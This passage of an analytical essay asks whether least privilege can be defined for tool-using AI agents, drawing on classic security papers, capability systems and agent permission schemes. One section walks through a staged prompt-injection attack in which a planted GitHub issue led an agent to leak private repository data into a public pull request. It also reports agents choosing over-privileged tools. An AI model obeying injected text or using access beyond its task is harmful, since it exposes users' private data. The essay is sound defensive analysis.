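# Whether Least Privilege Is Well Defined for General-Purpose AI Agents

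## Least privilege and tool-using AI agents

Least privilege is the computer security principle that every program and user of a system should have only the permissions their job requires. The idea is about fifty years old and comes from a time when many people shared one large computer.

The principle of least privilege assumes that someone can list the privileges a program needs for its job, as they can for a payroll program. A general-purpose AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions with software tools to complete whatever task it receives. It may summarise a document and then repair a program, working out the steps as it goes. Security researchers disagree about whether such an agent has a definite "least set of privileges", and whether anyone could identify or enforce that set.

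### The principle and its purposes

Jerome Saltzer, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out the principle in *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics* (1974), a paper about a time-sharing operating system that ran there. He asked that every program and "every privileged user" work with "the least amount of privilege necessary to complete the job". Later authors mostly quote the version he published with Michael Schroeder in 1975, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Saltzer and Schroeder extended the rule to all users, privileged or not, and asked that users operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job".

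The change from "amount" to "set" matters. One can always reduce an amount a little further, but two different sets of permissions may each be enough for a job without either containing the other, in which case neither is the least.

Saltzer and Schroeder give three reasons for the principle. Mainly, it limits the damage that an accident or error can do. It also reduces the number of ways privileged programs can interact, which makes unintended or improper uses of a privilege less likely. If someone suspects that a privilege was misused, there are also fewer programs to audit. They compare the principle to the military rule of "need-to-know" and add that designers can use it to decide where to put internal firewalls. Saltzer's August 1973 draft, *Protection and Control of Information Sharing in Multics*, already contains the principle but gives only the reasons about accidents and audits.

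None of these purposes requires an exact minimum. Removing one unneeded permission from a program reduces the possible damage and shortens the audit, even if a dozen others remain. Saltzer and Schroeder seem to have agreed. They wrote that their design principles, including least privilege, are not absolute rules and "serve best as warnings". When a design breaks one, the designer should check that the resulting trouble is either accounted for or unimportant.

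Their opening example shows the kind of job they had in mind. An airline's reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for passengers the agent can name. A boarding agent may also print the passenger list for the flights they handle. The airline withholds the list from the reservation agent so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management. Someone who knows the airline could write down these permissions in an afternoon, and they would still be correct a month later.

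Current official definitions are stricter about excess privilege. The glossary of the US standards institute NIST gives one definition of *least privilege* that restricts users to the minimum necessary for their "assigned tasks" and another that allows each entity the minimum it needs "to perform its function". For a payroll program, both definitions permit the same access. But a general-purpose agent's function is to do whatever task it is given, so the function-based definition would permit nearly everything that the task-based one forbids.

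### Permissions, grants, credentials and policies

A permission is a right, enforced by a system, to perform a given operation on a given resource, such as reading one file or writing to one database. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) represents a permission as a pair, an operation and a resource. A grant is the decision that gives a holder one or more permissions. A credential is what the holder presents to use them, such as a password or a token, which is a long string of characters that a program sends with each request. NIST's *credential* entry ties the word to identity, but many tokens also carry limits on what the holder may do.

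The access a user means to grant an agent can be narrower than the access its credential allows. For example, a user may decide to let an assistant read some bug reports, then give it a token that can rewrite the code because that was the token they had available.

A policy specifies in advance what a program or user may do. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, note that a developer normally writes the policy or an analyst infers it from the program's code. On an Android phone, for example, an app's developer chooses permissions from the operating system's list, and the user sees the chosen permissions when installing the app. Because the app does a fixed set of things, an outsider can inspect its code to check whether it needs the permissions it requests.

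### How an agent acts, and with whose access

An agent's model reads a user's request in ordinary language, along with descriptions of the available tools. It then produces a tool call, which instructs software outside the model to perform an operation. The software returns the result as text. The model reads it and chooses the next call, and this repeats until the model stops. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who wants an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a file. The agent might search the mailbox, fetch several messages and write to the disk. No developer wrote that sequence beforehand, so an analyst has no finished program to inspect.

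Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that programs called MCP servers use to offer tools to a model. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study that counted tens of thousands of these servers.

Whether a tool call succeeds depends on the credential behind it, and agents get credentials in two ways. A user can delegate some or all of their rights to the agent, which then acts in the user's name, or an organisation can give the agent its own identity and permissions. Parkinson and colleagues note that in both cases the access stays fixed once issued, and that the part of the agent that chooses actions cannot see how much access it has.

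According to Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026), teams often cannot say which arrangement they are using, or whether they are using a mixture. They then face the question after an incident, when the logs show which tool ran but nobody can establish who authorised it. Microsoft recommends giving each agent a dedicated identity, a named owner and a written statement of what it may do and why. This is sound advice for an agent that files expense reports, but an accurate statement of purpose for a general assistant would be something like "whatever its user asks", which rules out very little.

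### The coding assistant

Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a website where programmers keep code in repositories and discuss faults in threads called issues. The assistant connects through GitHub's own MCP server, using a personal access token of the older, "classic" type to which the user has granted the broad "repo" scope. A scope is a named group of permissions, according to GitHub's *Authorizing OAuth apps*. According to its *Scopes for OAuth apps*, "repo" includes read and write access to code in public and private repositories, as well as control over collaborators, invitations and, for organisations, team memberships. A classic token also gives access to every repository its owner can reach, according to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*.

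That token lets the assistant use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in all of those repositories. The user asks it to summarise the open issues of one repository, which requires two read-only tools on that repository alone.

The user could have granted narrower access. GitHub also offers fine-grained tokens, which a user can limit to reading chosen repositories. Since December 2025, users have been able to manually restrict the server to named tools, and one published example allows only two, for reading files and reading issues (GitHub, 2025). In January 2026, the server began hiding any tool that a classic token's scopes do not cover (GitHub, 2026). That change does not help this user, because the "repo" scope gives access to the 40 tools.

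The user next asks the assistant to fix a failing build, the automatic process that assembles the code and runs its tests. The assistant must now write code, which the read-only token that suited the summary does not allow. The task after that may concern a different repository. The user can issue a new token for each task, which is tedious, or a single token broad enough for the week's work, which gives every task more access than it needs. Most people will choose the second option.

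Counting an agent's tools also misses some of its excess privilege. An assistant with only the two tools it needs could still use them on the wrong repository. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) names five levels at which someone has to define the minimum: which tools the agent sees, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, which object the call names, how much data comes back, and how much authority a sub-agent receives.

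### An attack on such a set-up

Surplus access matters more because people other than the user can direct the agent. An agent reads web pages, emails and issues that strangers have written. Prompt injection is text in such material that the agent treats as an instruction. The user's request and the stranger's text reach the model in the same form, and Christodorescu and colleagues observe that current systems have trouble establishing where an instruction came from. They add that a filter cannot simply discard the instructions an agent finds while working, since agents often need them, such as those in a tool's documentation.

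Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) showed that an agent with access to both public and private repositories can be tricked into leaking private data. The security firm set up a public repository containing a Pacman game and several private repositories under the same account. Anyone can file an issue on a public repository, so the researchers, acting as the attacker, filed one with instructions to collect information about the repository's author. When the user asked the agent, which ran on Claude 4 Opus, about the open issues, it read the planted issue, fetched material from the private repositories and published it in a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public one. The leak included the user's salary and plans to move to South America.

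This was a staged demonstration by a firm that sells protection against such attacks, but the mechanism does not depend on anything specific to the demonstration. The server's code had no bug, and heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* traced the exposure to the server working on the user's own account. By default, the application asked users to confirm each tool call, but Invariant Labs said that many choose "Always Allow" and stop checking. Parkinson and colleagues report a vendor's finding that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts.

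Parkinson and colleagues note that a fine-grained token with read access to only the one repository would have prevented the attack. The agent would have had no private data to fetch and no way to publish it. GitHub (2025) announced a different safeguard that August, which scans tool calls involving public repositories for passwords and other secrets. Such a scan protects credentials but not other private information, such as salaries.

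The attack is a good argument for least privilege, but it does little to show that the principle has no meaning for agents. Anyone who had thought about this request beforehand could have named a narrow set of permissions for it, and the user granted far more than that.

### Three complaints

People who say that least privilege fails for general-purpose agents may mean any of three things, and evidence for one often does not support the others.

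They may mean that no least set exists. Suppose the build fails because of a faulty library in a second repository, and the build always fetches the library's latest version. A programmer could repair the library, which requires write access to the second repository, or work around the fault in the first, which requires write access there. Either fix is enough, and neither set of permissions contains the other. The request "Fix the build" does not settle the choice, and Christodorescu and colleagues find that requests to agents are often underspecified in this way. More information about the code would not help, because the choice depends on what the user wants.

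Or they may mean that the least set of permissions exists but nobody can know it in time. The permissions for a repair may depend on which file contains the fault, and the agent learns that only by starting work. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) is more hopeful. It argues that organisations granted access by role because nobody could reissue an employee's permissions for every task, whereas an agent's task arrives as machine-readable text, so software can compute the permissions as it assigns the work. That is plausible for the issue summary, where the request names the repository and the operation, but less so for the build, where the request names only the symptom. *Authorization Architectures* also cautions that deriving permissions from a request can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may ask for more than the user intended.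 Permissions can also become too broad over time without an attacker. Microsoft describes teams that give an agent a read-only role, later want it to fix the problems it finds, and grant broader access than they intended because that is quicker than redesigning the role.

The remaining complaint is that the system cannot enforce the least set of permissions even when everyone knows what it is. GitHub is an unusually clear example. Its OAuth scheme, a standard way for users to lend access to third-party applications, has no read-only scope for source code, so an application that only reads code must also receive permission to change it. Fine-grained tokens can grant read access alone, but they do not work for contributions to public repositories of which the user is not a member. For those, the user needs a classic token, with all the access it grants. GitHub says that it intends to close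 these gaps in fine-grained tokens. These are product defects that a better product would remove without any change to the principle of least privilege.

Parkinson and colleagues cite a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more privilege than they needed, and a vendor's analysis in which the identities it examined used 1% of their permissions. These often-cited statistics show that excess privilege is normal, and was normal well before agents. They don't show whether the people responsible could not find the minimum, could not impose it, or did not try. Parkinson and colleagues also cite a more specific result: across 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 language-model agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time when a lower-privileged one would have been enough. To score that test, the researchers had to know which lower-privileged tool was enough in each scenario.

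## The assumption that a program's needs can be listed

The people who made least privilege a standard rule of computer security assumed, like the researchers who scored that test, that someone could know what a program needs.

### What the classic texts ask of a designer

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote of "the job" in the singular, and other passages in their paper show that they expected a designer to know that job in detail. They argued that least privilege reduces interactions among privileged programs to "the minimum for correct operation", which is definite only if someone has already decided what correct operation is. Under their companion principle of fail-safe defaults, a program starts with no access, and the designer must justify its access to each object before the program runs.

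Matt Bishop's textbook definition, in *Design Principles* (2002), bases the privileges of a subject (a user or a running program) on "its task". Bishop adds that the subject's function, not its identity, should determine its rights. If an action requires extra rights, the subject should give them up as soon as the action ends. The rights should also match the need closely, so a program that only adds lines to a file should be able to append to it but not change what is already there.

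Bishop uses a mail server as his example and lists everything it needs. The server must reach the network port where mail arrives, create files in a spool directory (a holding area for messages awaiting delivery) and alter those files to copy in the message and correct the address. Once it has finished writing a message, it should give up its access to that file. It should have no access to users' files, or to any others except its own configuration files.

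Bishop also says that if the server cannot create a file in the spool directory, it should close the connection, report an error and stop. It should not try to store the message elsewhere, since an attacker could then use the server against files and disks unrelated to mail. This instruction specifies the method as well as the result, which is a large part of why the list of permissions is so short. If the server could put mail wherever it found room, many different lists would be possible.

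The lecture slides *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* summarize least privilege as an instruction to "[f]igure out exactly what capabilities a program requires in order to run" and grant those, and the next line adds, "This is not easy".

### When a least set exists

A set of permissions is sufficient for a job if a program could complete the job with only those permissions. A least set is a sufficient set that is contained in every other sufficient set. One exists exactly when the permissions common to all the sufficient sets are themselves sufficient.

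To prove this, let M be the common part, the intersection of all the sufficient sets. If M is sufficient, it is a least set, since every sufficient set contains it. Conversely, suppose a least set L exists. Every sufficient set contains L, so M contains L. L is itself sufficient, so L contains M. M and L are therefore the same set, so M is sufficient and a job has at most one least set.

Suppose a backup program copies three files, a, b and c, into one named archive every night. If no other copies of the files exist, every sufficient set must include permission to read a, b and c and to write the archive. These four permissions are enough to do the job, so they are the least set. But if the job allowed the archive to go on either of two disks, the sufficient sets would have only the three read permissions in common. Those are not enough to make a backup, so there would be no least set.

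An administrator can run this test by experiment if extra permissions never stop the job from working, which is usually true. The administrator starts with every permission, then removes one at a time, runs the job, and restores that permission before removing the next. If the job fails without a permission, every sufficient set must include it. The administrator then runs the job with only the permissions whose removal caused a failure. If the job succeeds, those permissions are the least set; otherwise, there is no least set. With 40 permissions, this takes 41 trials.

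A more obvious method is to remove permissions permanently until the job needs every one that remains. This always produces a minimal set, but if the job has several minimal sets, the order of removal determines which one results, and the procedure does not show that the others exist.

The test also depends on how permissions are listed. Suppose a program adds lines to a log, and an administrator lists "write" and "append" as two unrelated permissions. Either would be sufficient on its own, so there would be two sufficient sets with nothing in common, and the test would wrongly show that no least set exists. The administrator has to split "write" into the right to append and the right to overwrite. The least set then contains only the right to append.

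In a draft textbook, the Cornell computer scientist Fred Schneider (2007) expressed the same ideal in terms of policies, recommending the strongest policy that still lets a system accomplish its goals. A stronger policy gives some users or programs fewer privileges, or requires more privileges for some operations. But two policies can each be stricter than the other in different places, so there may be no strongest policy, for the same reason that there may be no least set.

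### Four conditions

The test covers only whether a least set exists. Anyone who wants to grant that set, and to gain something by doing so, relies on four conditions:

1. Someone has fixed the job before granting the permissions.
2. Someone can tell which sets of permissions are sufficient for the job.
3. One sufficient set lies inside all the others.
4. Limiting the holder's permissions limits what the holder can bring about.

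Which sets of privileges are sufficient depends on the job, so they can't be compared until someone has specified the job. If nobody can tell which sets are sufficient, a least set may exist without anyone being able to identify it. The test described above requires one sufficient set to lie inside all the others. A job can fail this test even when everyone knows all the sufficient sets, as the backup with two possible disks does.

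The condition about what the holder can bring about affects whether granting the least set limits damage, not whether that set exists. Limiting damage was Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason for the principle. They ask whether there is any way that a user called O'Hara could access file X. Answering requires checking whether O'Hara has access, then whether O'Hara may change who has access, then whether O'Hara may change who may change it, and so on. *The Structure of Authority* (Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro, 2005) says it is unclear whether the principle means least permission or least authority. Authority is broader because it includes what a program can cause through others. Even the backup program could alter file a without permission to write to it, if an administrator later restored the file from a corrupted archive.

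### Needs that depend on the input

The backup program does the same thing every night. Most programs do different things depending on user input, which makes it harder to specify the job in advance and to tell which permissions are sufficient.

Administrators faced this problem with Java, a programming language with built-in checks on what code may do, because they had to decide which rights to grant each program. *Access Rights Analysis for Java* (Koved, Pistoia and Kershenbaum, 2002) describes the usual procedure. A developer reads the documentation, which is often missing, misleading or out of date, then runs the program, notes which operations the system refuses, grants the missing rights and tries again. The lecture slides suggest the same approach but warn that it is hard to test every feature of a program. If the tests miss a right the program needs, the program fails after it has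 gone into use. Some administrators avoid such failures by granting broad rights from the start.

Koved and colleagues proposed analysing the code without running it. Their tool traces every path through a program that leads to a security check and collects the permissions those checks require. It could handle programs and libraries totalling more than 20,000 classes, the units that make up Java code. In one of their examples, a method reads one of two files depending on a random number. Nobody can tell in advance which one, so the tool lists permission to read both.

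Any single run of that method needs only one of the two permissions, but the method's least set contains both because either could be needed. In general, if each run of a program has a least set, the program's least set is the union of those sets. A program whose needs vary can therefore still have a least set, but each run holds permissions that only other runs need. This excess is trivial with two file names, but for a program that opens whatever file its user chooses, the union includes every file the user has. In Schneider's textbook example, a spell checker probably needs to read the dictionary and the document on the screen, while the text editor it belongs to needs to read and write the user's files in general.

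Miller and colleagues show that a program's needs also depend on how it receives its instructions. Unix, the family of operating systems that includes Linux, has two commands that can copy a file. The user gives the first, cp, the names of two files, and cp opens them itself, so it must have the authority to open any file the user might name. With the second, cat, the shell (the program that interprets the user's commands) can open both files and pass them to cat, which then needs only to read one and write the other. The least authority needed for the same job therefore covers all the user's files with cp, but only two with cat.

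In practice, Unix gives both commands all the user's authority. Miller and colleagues observe that nearly every program a user launches gets the same authority, including Solitaire, which only needs to draw in its window, receive the player's clicks and save the score.

They conclude that nobody can determine the right amount of authority until someone makes a request, and that a system should grant it then, "just-in-time", instead of in advance, "just-in-case". They argue that a configuration file cannot contain the right permissions because the least authority a program needs changes as it runs. This is an argument against fixing the list when the program starts, not against least privilege itself, and they describe two working systems that follow the just-in-time approach.

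For that last point they cite Schneider's 2003 essay *Least privilege and more*. New enforcement methods had made it possible to write a separate policy for each application, and Schneider warned that taking advantage of this might be difficult in theory as well as in practice. Better enforcement lets a designer impose a more exact policy, but the designer still has to work out what that policy should be.

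### Permissions that are coarser than the need

A system may also be unable to grant a program only the permissions it needs. The backup program needs four permissions, but on a traditional Unix system it would probably run as root, an account to which Unix applies no access controls. Bishop notes that people who create backups this way can also delete files. He says most systems lack the fine-grained permissions needed to apply the principle precisely, so designers apply it as best they can. According to the lecture slides, some programs run as root just to get one small privilege, such as the right to use a low-numbered network port. An attacker who exploits a flaw in one of them controls the whole machine.

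Schneider calls least privilege impossible to implement when one privilege covers several objects or operations. Giving each operation on each object its own privilege would solve this, but then someone has to allocate millions of privileges. Few people would have the patience, and in 2007 Schneider saw remarkably little progress on software that could help.

A 2006 blog post, *The Myth of Least Privilege (or why we love equivalence classes)*, argues that designers should stop trying to achieve least privilege. It concerns SELinux, an extension of Linux that restricts each program according to a central policy. To achieve least privilege, the policy would have to list every library, configuration file and user file that each program needs. This would take an unwieldy number of rules, and some of the files do not exist when the policy is written. A policy can confine a mail program to the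 user's mail directory, but a word processor needs access to almost everything in the user's home directory, because nobody knows in advance which documents the user will open.

The post recommends sorting objects into equivalence classes, which SELinux calls types, and granting access to a whole class at a time. A program that needs one of the system's shared libraries may then read all of them. The post says this conflicts with least privilege, but that nobody really wants least privilege unless their entire system has 5,000 lines of code. It makes an exception for small embedded systems that have no users and whose code one company controls.

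The argument works well for libraries, since reading one too many does little harm. It is less convincing for documents. A policy that puts all the user's files in one class gives them no protection when a malicious document exploits a flaw in the word processor, a danger the post mentions. The grouping is also unavoidable only when someone has to write the rules in advance. In the example from Miller and colleagues, cat receives exactly the two files it needs without anyone writing a rule about either.

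If every file belongs to exactly one class, then a job with a least set of permissions also has a least set of classes, namely those that contain something the job needs. Research on roles shows why this may not hold when grants overlap.

In role-based access control, an administrator attaches permissions to roles, such as "academic staff", and users get those permissions by activating the role. A permission may belong to several roles. Chen and Crampton (2007), in *Inter-domain role mapping and least privilege*, note that such a system can implement least privilege through sessions, in which a user activates only some of their roles. To choose which roles to activate for a given request, earlier researchers had looked for the smallest number of roles that together carry exactly the requested permissions. Chen (2011), in *Analyzing and Developing Role-Based Access Control Models*, calls this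 problem "not well-defined", because there may be no set of roles that matches the request exactly.

Chen replaces it with two problems. The first, which prioritizes availability, is to find roles that cover the whole request with as few extra permissions as possible. The second, which prioritizes safety, is to find roles that cover as much of the request as possible with no extra permissions.

An example in the thesis has four items, which can be read as permissions, and four bundles of them, which can be read as roles: {1}, {2, 4}, {3, 4} and {1, 2, 4}. Suppose these are the only roles and a job needs only permission 4. Granting no role avoids unneeded permissions, but the job fails. For the job to succeed, the administrator must grant at least {2, 4} or {3, 4}. Each includes one unneeded permission, and neither is a subset of the other. The job therefore has a least set of permissions,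 {4}, but no least set of roles. The problem comes from how the roles are defined, and the administrator could fix it by creating a role with only permission 4.

Chen also finds that the safe version is easier to compute. There is always a single largest set of permissions that it can grant, and a computer can find that set quickly. The version that minimises extra permissions is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case efficiently.

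### Questions that no general procedure can answer

No procedure can work out the exact needs of every program, even with fine-grained permissions and the program's complete code. Schneider makes the related point that a perfect filter for blocking attacks would have to decide whether an incoming program is equivalent to a known attack, which no algorithm can do in all cases.

No algorithm can find the least set of permissions for every program. This follows from Alan Turing's proof that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Take any program Q that does not read a certain file x, and write a new program that runs Q and then reads x. The new program needs permission to read x exactly when Q stops, so an algorithm that could always find the least set would also decide whether Q stops.

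A least set still exists despite this result. Q either stops or it does not, so the new program's needs are definite even if nobody can determine them. The practical effect is modest, because nobody needs a universal algorithm to list the four permissions of a backup program. For harder programs, analysts can use a list that includes every needed permission and perhaps some unneeded ones. Koved and colleagues take this approach, but warn that an overly cautious analysis lists so many unneeded permissions that it violates least privilege and is useless in practice.

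They keep their lists short partly by tracking the file names the programmer wrote into the code. When a user supplies the name at run time, the code doesn't contain it. The shortest list certain to cover everything the program needs then includes every file the user could ask the program to open.

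## Shells, interpreters and plugin hosts

Some programs run instructions that other people supply, so their developers never see most of the work the programs do. A command shell runs whatever commands a user types, and an interpreter such as Python runs any program written in its language. A spreadsheet can run macros, which are small programs stored inside a document, often written by someone the user has never met. A code editor loads plugins that other people write after the editor's release.

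So nobody can specify the job before granting the permissions, and this was true decades before language models. An interpreter needs a few permissions of its own, such as to read its libraries and the script. The script determines the rest. For example, a script that deletes a file needs permission to delete that file, while an empty script needs no others.

If an administrator removed permissions to find the least set Python needs, the result would depend on which script they ran. If they defined the job as "run any script the user might write", the least set would include every permission the user holds, because a script could use any of them. This set would meet the definition of least privilege without excluding any of the user's permissions.

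### Running everything with the user's rights

The common practice of giving every program all its user's rights avoids the question of which rights each program needs. This is defensible for a shell, since its user may ask for anything. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, object that the same systems give all these rights to programs that need very few. Their example is the card game Solitaire, which could search the player's email for anything valuable and sell it on eBay. It could do this without exploiting a bug or breaking any of the system's rules, so Miller and Shapiro blame the way designers think about access control, not faulty code.

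Miller and colleagues describe poor options for a player who wants to give Solitaire fewer rights. The game could run as an applet, a program inside a web page with almost no rights, but then it could not let the player save the score to a file of their choice. A sandbox, which confines a program to a set of rights, is a middle course, but in most sandboxes someone has to specify those rights before the program starts. Others let the user add rights as the program runs, which causes "a torrent of annoying security dialog boxes".

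Spreadsheets make the problem worse because the document is also a program. In the same paper, a user named Barb opens a file called killer.xls in Excel. Her system treats whatever Excel does as what Barb wants, although she wrote neither Excel nor the spreadsheet. If she has enabled macros, the file can delete her documents and send itself to her friends, even if she, her administrator and her operating system all do their jobs perfectly.

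Many plugin hosts work the same way. According to *Extension runtime security*, an extension to VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, can do anything the editor can, including reading and writing files, making network requests and running other programs. Docker's *Extension security* gives a similar account of Docker Desktop, whose extensions have the permissions of the user running it. Microsoft scans VS Code extensions for malware, runs them in a test environment and verifies some publishers' domain names. These checks help keep out malicious extensions, but they don't determine which permissions a legitimate one needs, so a spelling checker and a deployment tool receive the same permissions.

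The editor Zed gives its users more control by letting them limit which commands extensions may run, where extensions may download files from and which packages they may install, according to Zed's *Extension Capabilities*. The documentation warns that removing all these rights will probably break many extensions. The documented setting is a single list for all extensions, so it has to be broad enough for the extension that needs the most rights. If that extension must be able to run any command, limiting downloads protects very little, because a command can download files too.

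Web servers have a similar problem. Krohn, Efstathopoulos and colleagues note in *Make Least Privilege a Right (Not a Privilege)* that a typical server runs many unrelated scripts in one process. A flaw in any script exposes all the others, even if the server as a whole is confined.

### Two ways to copy a file

Miller and colleagues want systems to grant authority when someone makes a request, and the simplest way is for the request to carry the authority. They compare how two file-copying commands, cp and cat, get their authority. When a user types `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the shell passes cp two strings, "foo.txt" and "bar.txt", which carry no rights. The cp program then sends the operating system a request to open each file by name, and the system checks whether the user may open it.

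To get the same result with cat, the user types `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`. Because of the angle brackets, the shell opens foo.txt for reading and bar.txt for writing before it starts cat. Cat receives two file descriptors, small numbers that stand for files already open, and copies the first file's contents to the second without receiving either file's name.

Nobody can say in advance which files cp or cat will handle, and across all possible uses cat handles as many as cp. But cp needs the rights for every possible request before any request arrives, while cat could start with none and receive two when a request comes. An object that both designates a resource, meaning it indicates which one is meant, and authorises some use of it is called a capability. An open file descriptor is an example. Norm Hardy, an early designer of capability systems, put the rule as "don't separate designation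 from authority". Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017) explains the phrase at length.

Unix still runs cat with all the user's rights, so Krohn and colleagues propose letting a program read and write files that are already open while blocking the system calls that open new ones. They argue that starting with no rights and adding them is easier and less error-prone than starting with all rights and taking some away. Taking rights away was laborious in their own web server. Before starting a worker process, a launcher with full control of the machine had to build a restricted file area, find unused user and group numbers, change the owner of the worker's program file and kill any process already using those numbers.

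Plash, a Unix shell first released in the 2000s, applied the additive approach to ordinary commands. Typing a file's name on the command line also grants access to it. Leonard, in *New toy*, gives the example of `cat text`, which lets cat read the file "text" and no other user file. The command rm can't delete the file unless the user puts an arrow before its name, which grants permission to write. According to Savannah's *Plash*, the shell replaces the standard library function that opens files with one that sends the request to a separate file server, which returns an open file if the program has permission. Existing programs run without modification, so a user could confine cp as tightly as cat. Therefore, cp seems to need broad access because of the way Unix looks up file names, and a system that looks them up differently can remove that need.

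Leonard's method is less precise for another example, the command `make`. `make` builds software by following instructions in a file, and the user does not type the names of the files it will change. Leonard grants it write access to the current directory and its subdirectories. This is much better than granting access to the whole account, but the directory is a convenient boundary, and `make` probably needs less access.

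Passing open files also prevents an attack that a least set would not. Hardy once worked for a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, which translates source code into machine code, wrote billing records to an accounting file that customers could not change. It also wrote its output to any file the customer named, and someone eventually named the accounting file. Because the compiler had permission to write to that file, the system let it overwrite the billing records.

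The compiler had no unnecessary permissions to remove. It needed access to the accounting file to bill customers and to their files to deliver results, but it could not specify which permission it was using for which purpose. Hardy called this the "confused deputy" problem. Under the other arrangement, the operators would have handed the compiler an open accounting file, and the customer would have handed it an open output file. A customer who could not open the accounting file could not have handed it over as the output file.

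### Choosing a file as a way of granting it

Most computer users never type a shell command, but they do choose files in windows. When someone opens a document in Microsoft Word, the operating system usually draws the file-picker window. It then gives Word the chosen file's path as a string, and Word sends the string back with a request to open the file, much as cp does. Word can send any other file's path instead, and the system will check only whether the user has access to that file.

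Habitat Chronicles describes a small change in which Word starts with no access to files or the network. When the user picks a document, the operating system opens it and gives Word the open file. Word could still ruin that document, but it could not read other documents or send this one to a stranger's server. The user clicks exactly as before and answers no security question, because picking the file also grants Word access to it.

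Polaris, a prototype from HP Labs, did this for existing Windows programs. It ran Excel in a separate account that started with almost no rights, and when the user double-clicked a spreadsheet or picked it in the file dialog, Polaris gave Excel the right to edit that file. Miller and colleagues report that Polaris users regularly left macros enabled. Krohn and colleagues were less satisfied with Polaris because it needed privileged access to the machine and its confined programs worked on copies, so another process had to carry each change back to the original.

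In *User-Driven Access Control* (2012), Roesner, Kohno and colleagues extended the idea from files to cameras, clipboards, location and other resources. They criticised lists of permissions that users approve when installing an app, because the app then keeps its access permanently and users give the lists little attention. They also criticised pop-up permission questions, which seem pointless to users who have just asked for the thing, so users learn to ignore them. In their design, apps embed access-granting buttons supplied by the operating system, so pressing the camera button both requests a photograph and permits it.

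This is safe only if the user actually pressed the button and meant to. The system accepts clicks on a button only after the whole button has been visible in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds, so that an app cannot slide a button under the user's finger. Other parts of the design stop apps from drawing over the buttons or faking input. In two studies, with 139 and 186 participants, the design appeared to match people's expectations better than existing systems did.

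Users cannot grant every right by pointing. Miller and colleagues call the email program the worst case among the programs that ordinary users run. It needs a dangerous combination of rights, and the user has to grant some of them, such as access to the mail server, in a fixed configuration instead of at each use. CapDesk, an experimental desktop that gives each program only what its user indicates, must itself hold all of the user's authority, because the user may indicate anything. The user therefore still has to trust a general-purpose program with every right, but only one such program instead of dozens.

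### Code that arrives while a program runs

Web browsers are probably the most widely used hosts for other people's programs, since almost every page includes scripts that the browser runs. This is an example of dynamic code loading, in which a running program fetches and executes new code. Christodorescu and colleagues note that operating systems, code editors and browsers all do this, and that the usual safeguard is a boundary between the main program and the new code.

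Browsers have several such boundaries. Content Security Policy determines which outside scripts a page may load. The Same-Origin Policy limits which page data a script from another site can access. Sandboxed frames isolate outside content within a page, and Subresource Integrity checks that a script has not changed since the page's developer approved it.

None of these boundaries requires anyone to work out what a particular script needs. The Same-Origin Policy applies the same rule to a game and a bank, and it leaves many scripts with more access than they use. Browser designers in effect decide what code from another site should never reach, which they can do without seeing the code. These boundaries also make some legitimate work awkward. Roesner and colleagues mention users who had to move photographs between two websites by downloading them from one and uploading them to the other.

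Christodorescu and colleagues compare an agent that follows instructions it finds while working to a program that loads code. Descriptions of MCP tools enter the agent this way, as do "skills", packages of instructions that users install to teach an agent a kind of task. A browser's defences do not transfer easily to agents. A browser usually knows which address a script came from, but the source of an instruction is hard to establish once it is in the agent's input. A browser's sandbox also enforces its limits every time, while training a model to prioritise some instructions over others works only with some probability. A web page has an owner who chooses which scripts to include, whereas an agent's user often gives an incomplete request and expects the agent to fill the gaps with whatever it discovers.

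The comparison is useful, but it is more about what directs the agent than what the agent can reach. Ordinary software outside the model can still confine the agent's actions. For example, VS Code offers a sandbox that limits which files and networks an agent's commands can access, although it covers only certain processes and not every tool.

### One run at a time

Experience with interpreters suggests looking for the least set of privileges for a single task rather than for an agent. Python has no useful least set, but a single run of a given script may have one. The grading program in *SHILL* (Moore, Dimoulas and colleagues, 2014) is a good example because it must run code that the program's author has never seen.

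In a programming course, students submit source code, and a script compiles and tests each submission. The script should not let a student copy another student's answer, change the tests or damage the server. Fixed permissions for the whole script cannot ensure this, because each run needs access to a different submission and no other. Moore and colleagues observe that setting up a separate sandbox for each run is so error-prone that users often don't bother.

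The scripting language SHILL attaches a contract to each script that specifies which resources the script takes and what it may do with each. The grading script's contract lists the submission and a directory of tests, both read-only; a working directory where the script may create subdirectories and have full control inside them; a log where it records the grade; and a bundle of whatever the compiler needs. Whoever starts the script supplies these resources, and the system refuses any operation outside the contract. The contract grants no network access, so neither the script nor the student's program can use the network.

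The student's code might do anything, but the limit does not depend on the student's intentions. Moore and colleagues can state the limit because they know what marking one submission involves, even though they cannot list the operations in advance. An agent's task can have the same structure. A request to correct the spelling in one document determines which document the agent must read and change, but leaves the agent free to choose the order of its edits.

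The contract probably grants more than the least set of rights. A typical submission will not use every right it has in the working directory, and the bundle for the compiler may be large, since running even a simple program can require many libraries. But the contract is short enough for a person to check and excludes the access that would do harm, which is enough for limiting damage.

Systems must also be able to grant rights to a single run. Miller, Yee and Shapiro note in *Capability Myths Demolished* that conventional access lists name user accounts, which administrators can track, rather than running programs, which appear and disappear constantly. Two runs of the same program by the same user therefore receive the same rights, even if they do very different work.

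Agents inherit this difficulty when they use a shell as a tool. According to GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions*, its agents' file tools can reach only files in the project's repository that Git isn't set to ignore, but their shell commands can reach all files, inside or outside the repository. The limit on the file tools therefore does little when an agent can run a command instead, and confining a run of such an agent requires confining the shell.

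### Scripts and sentences

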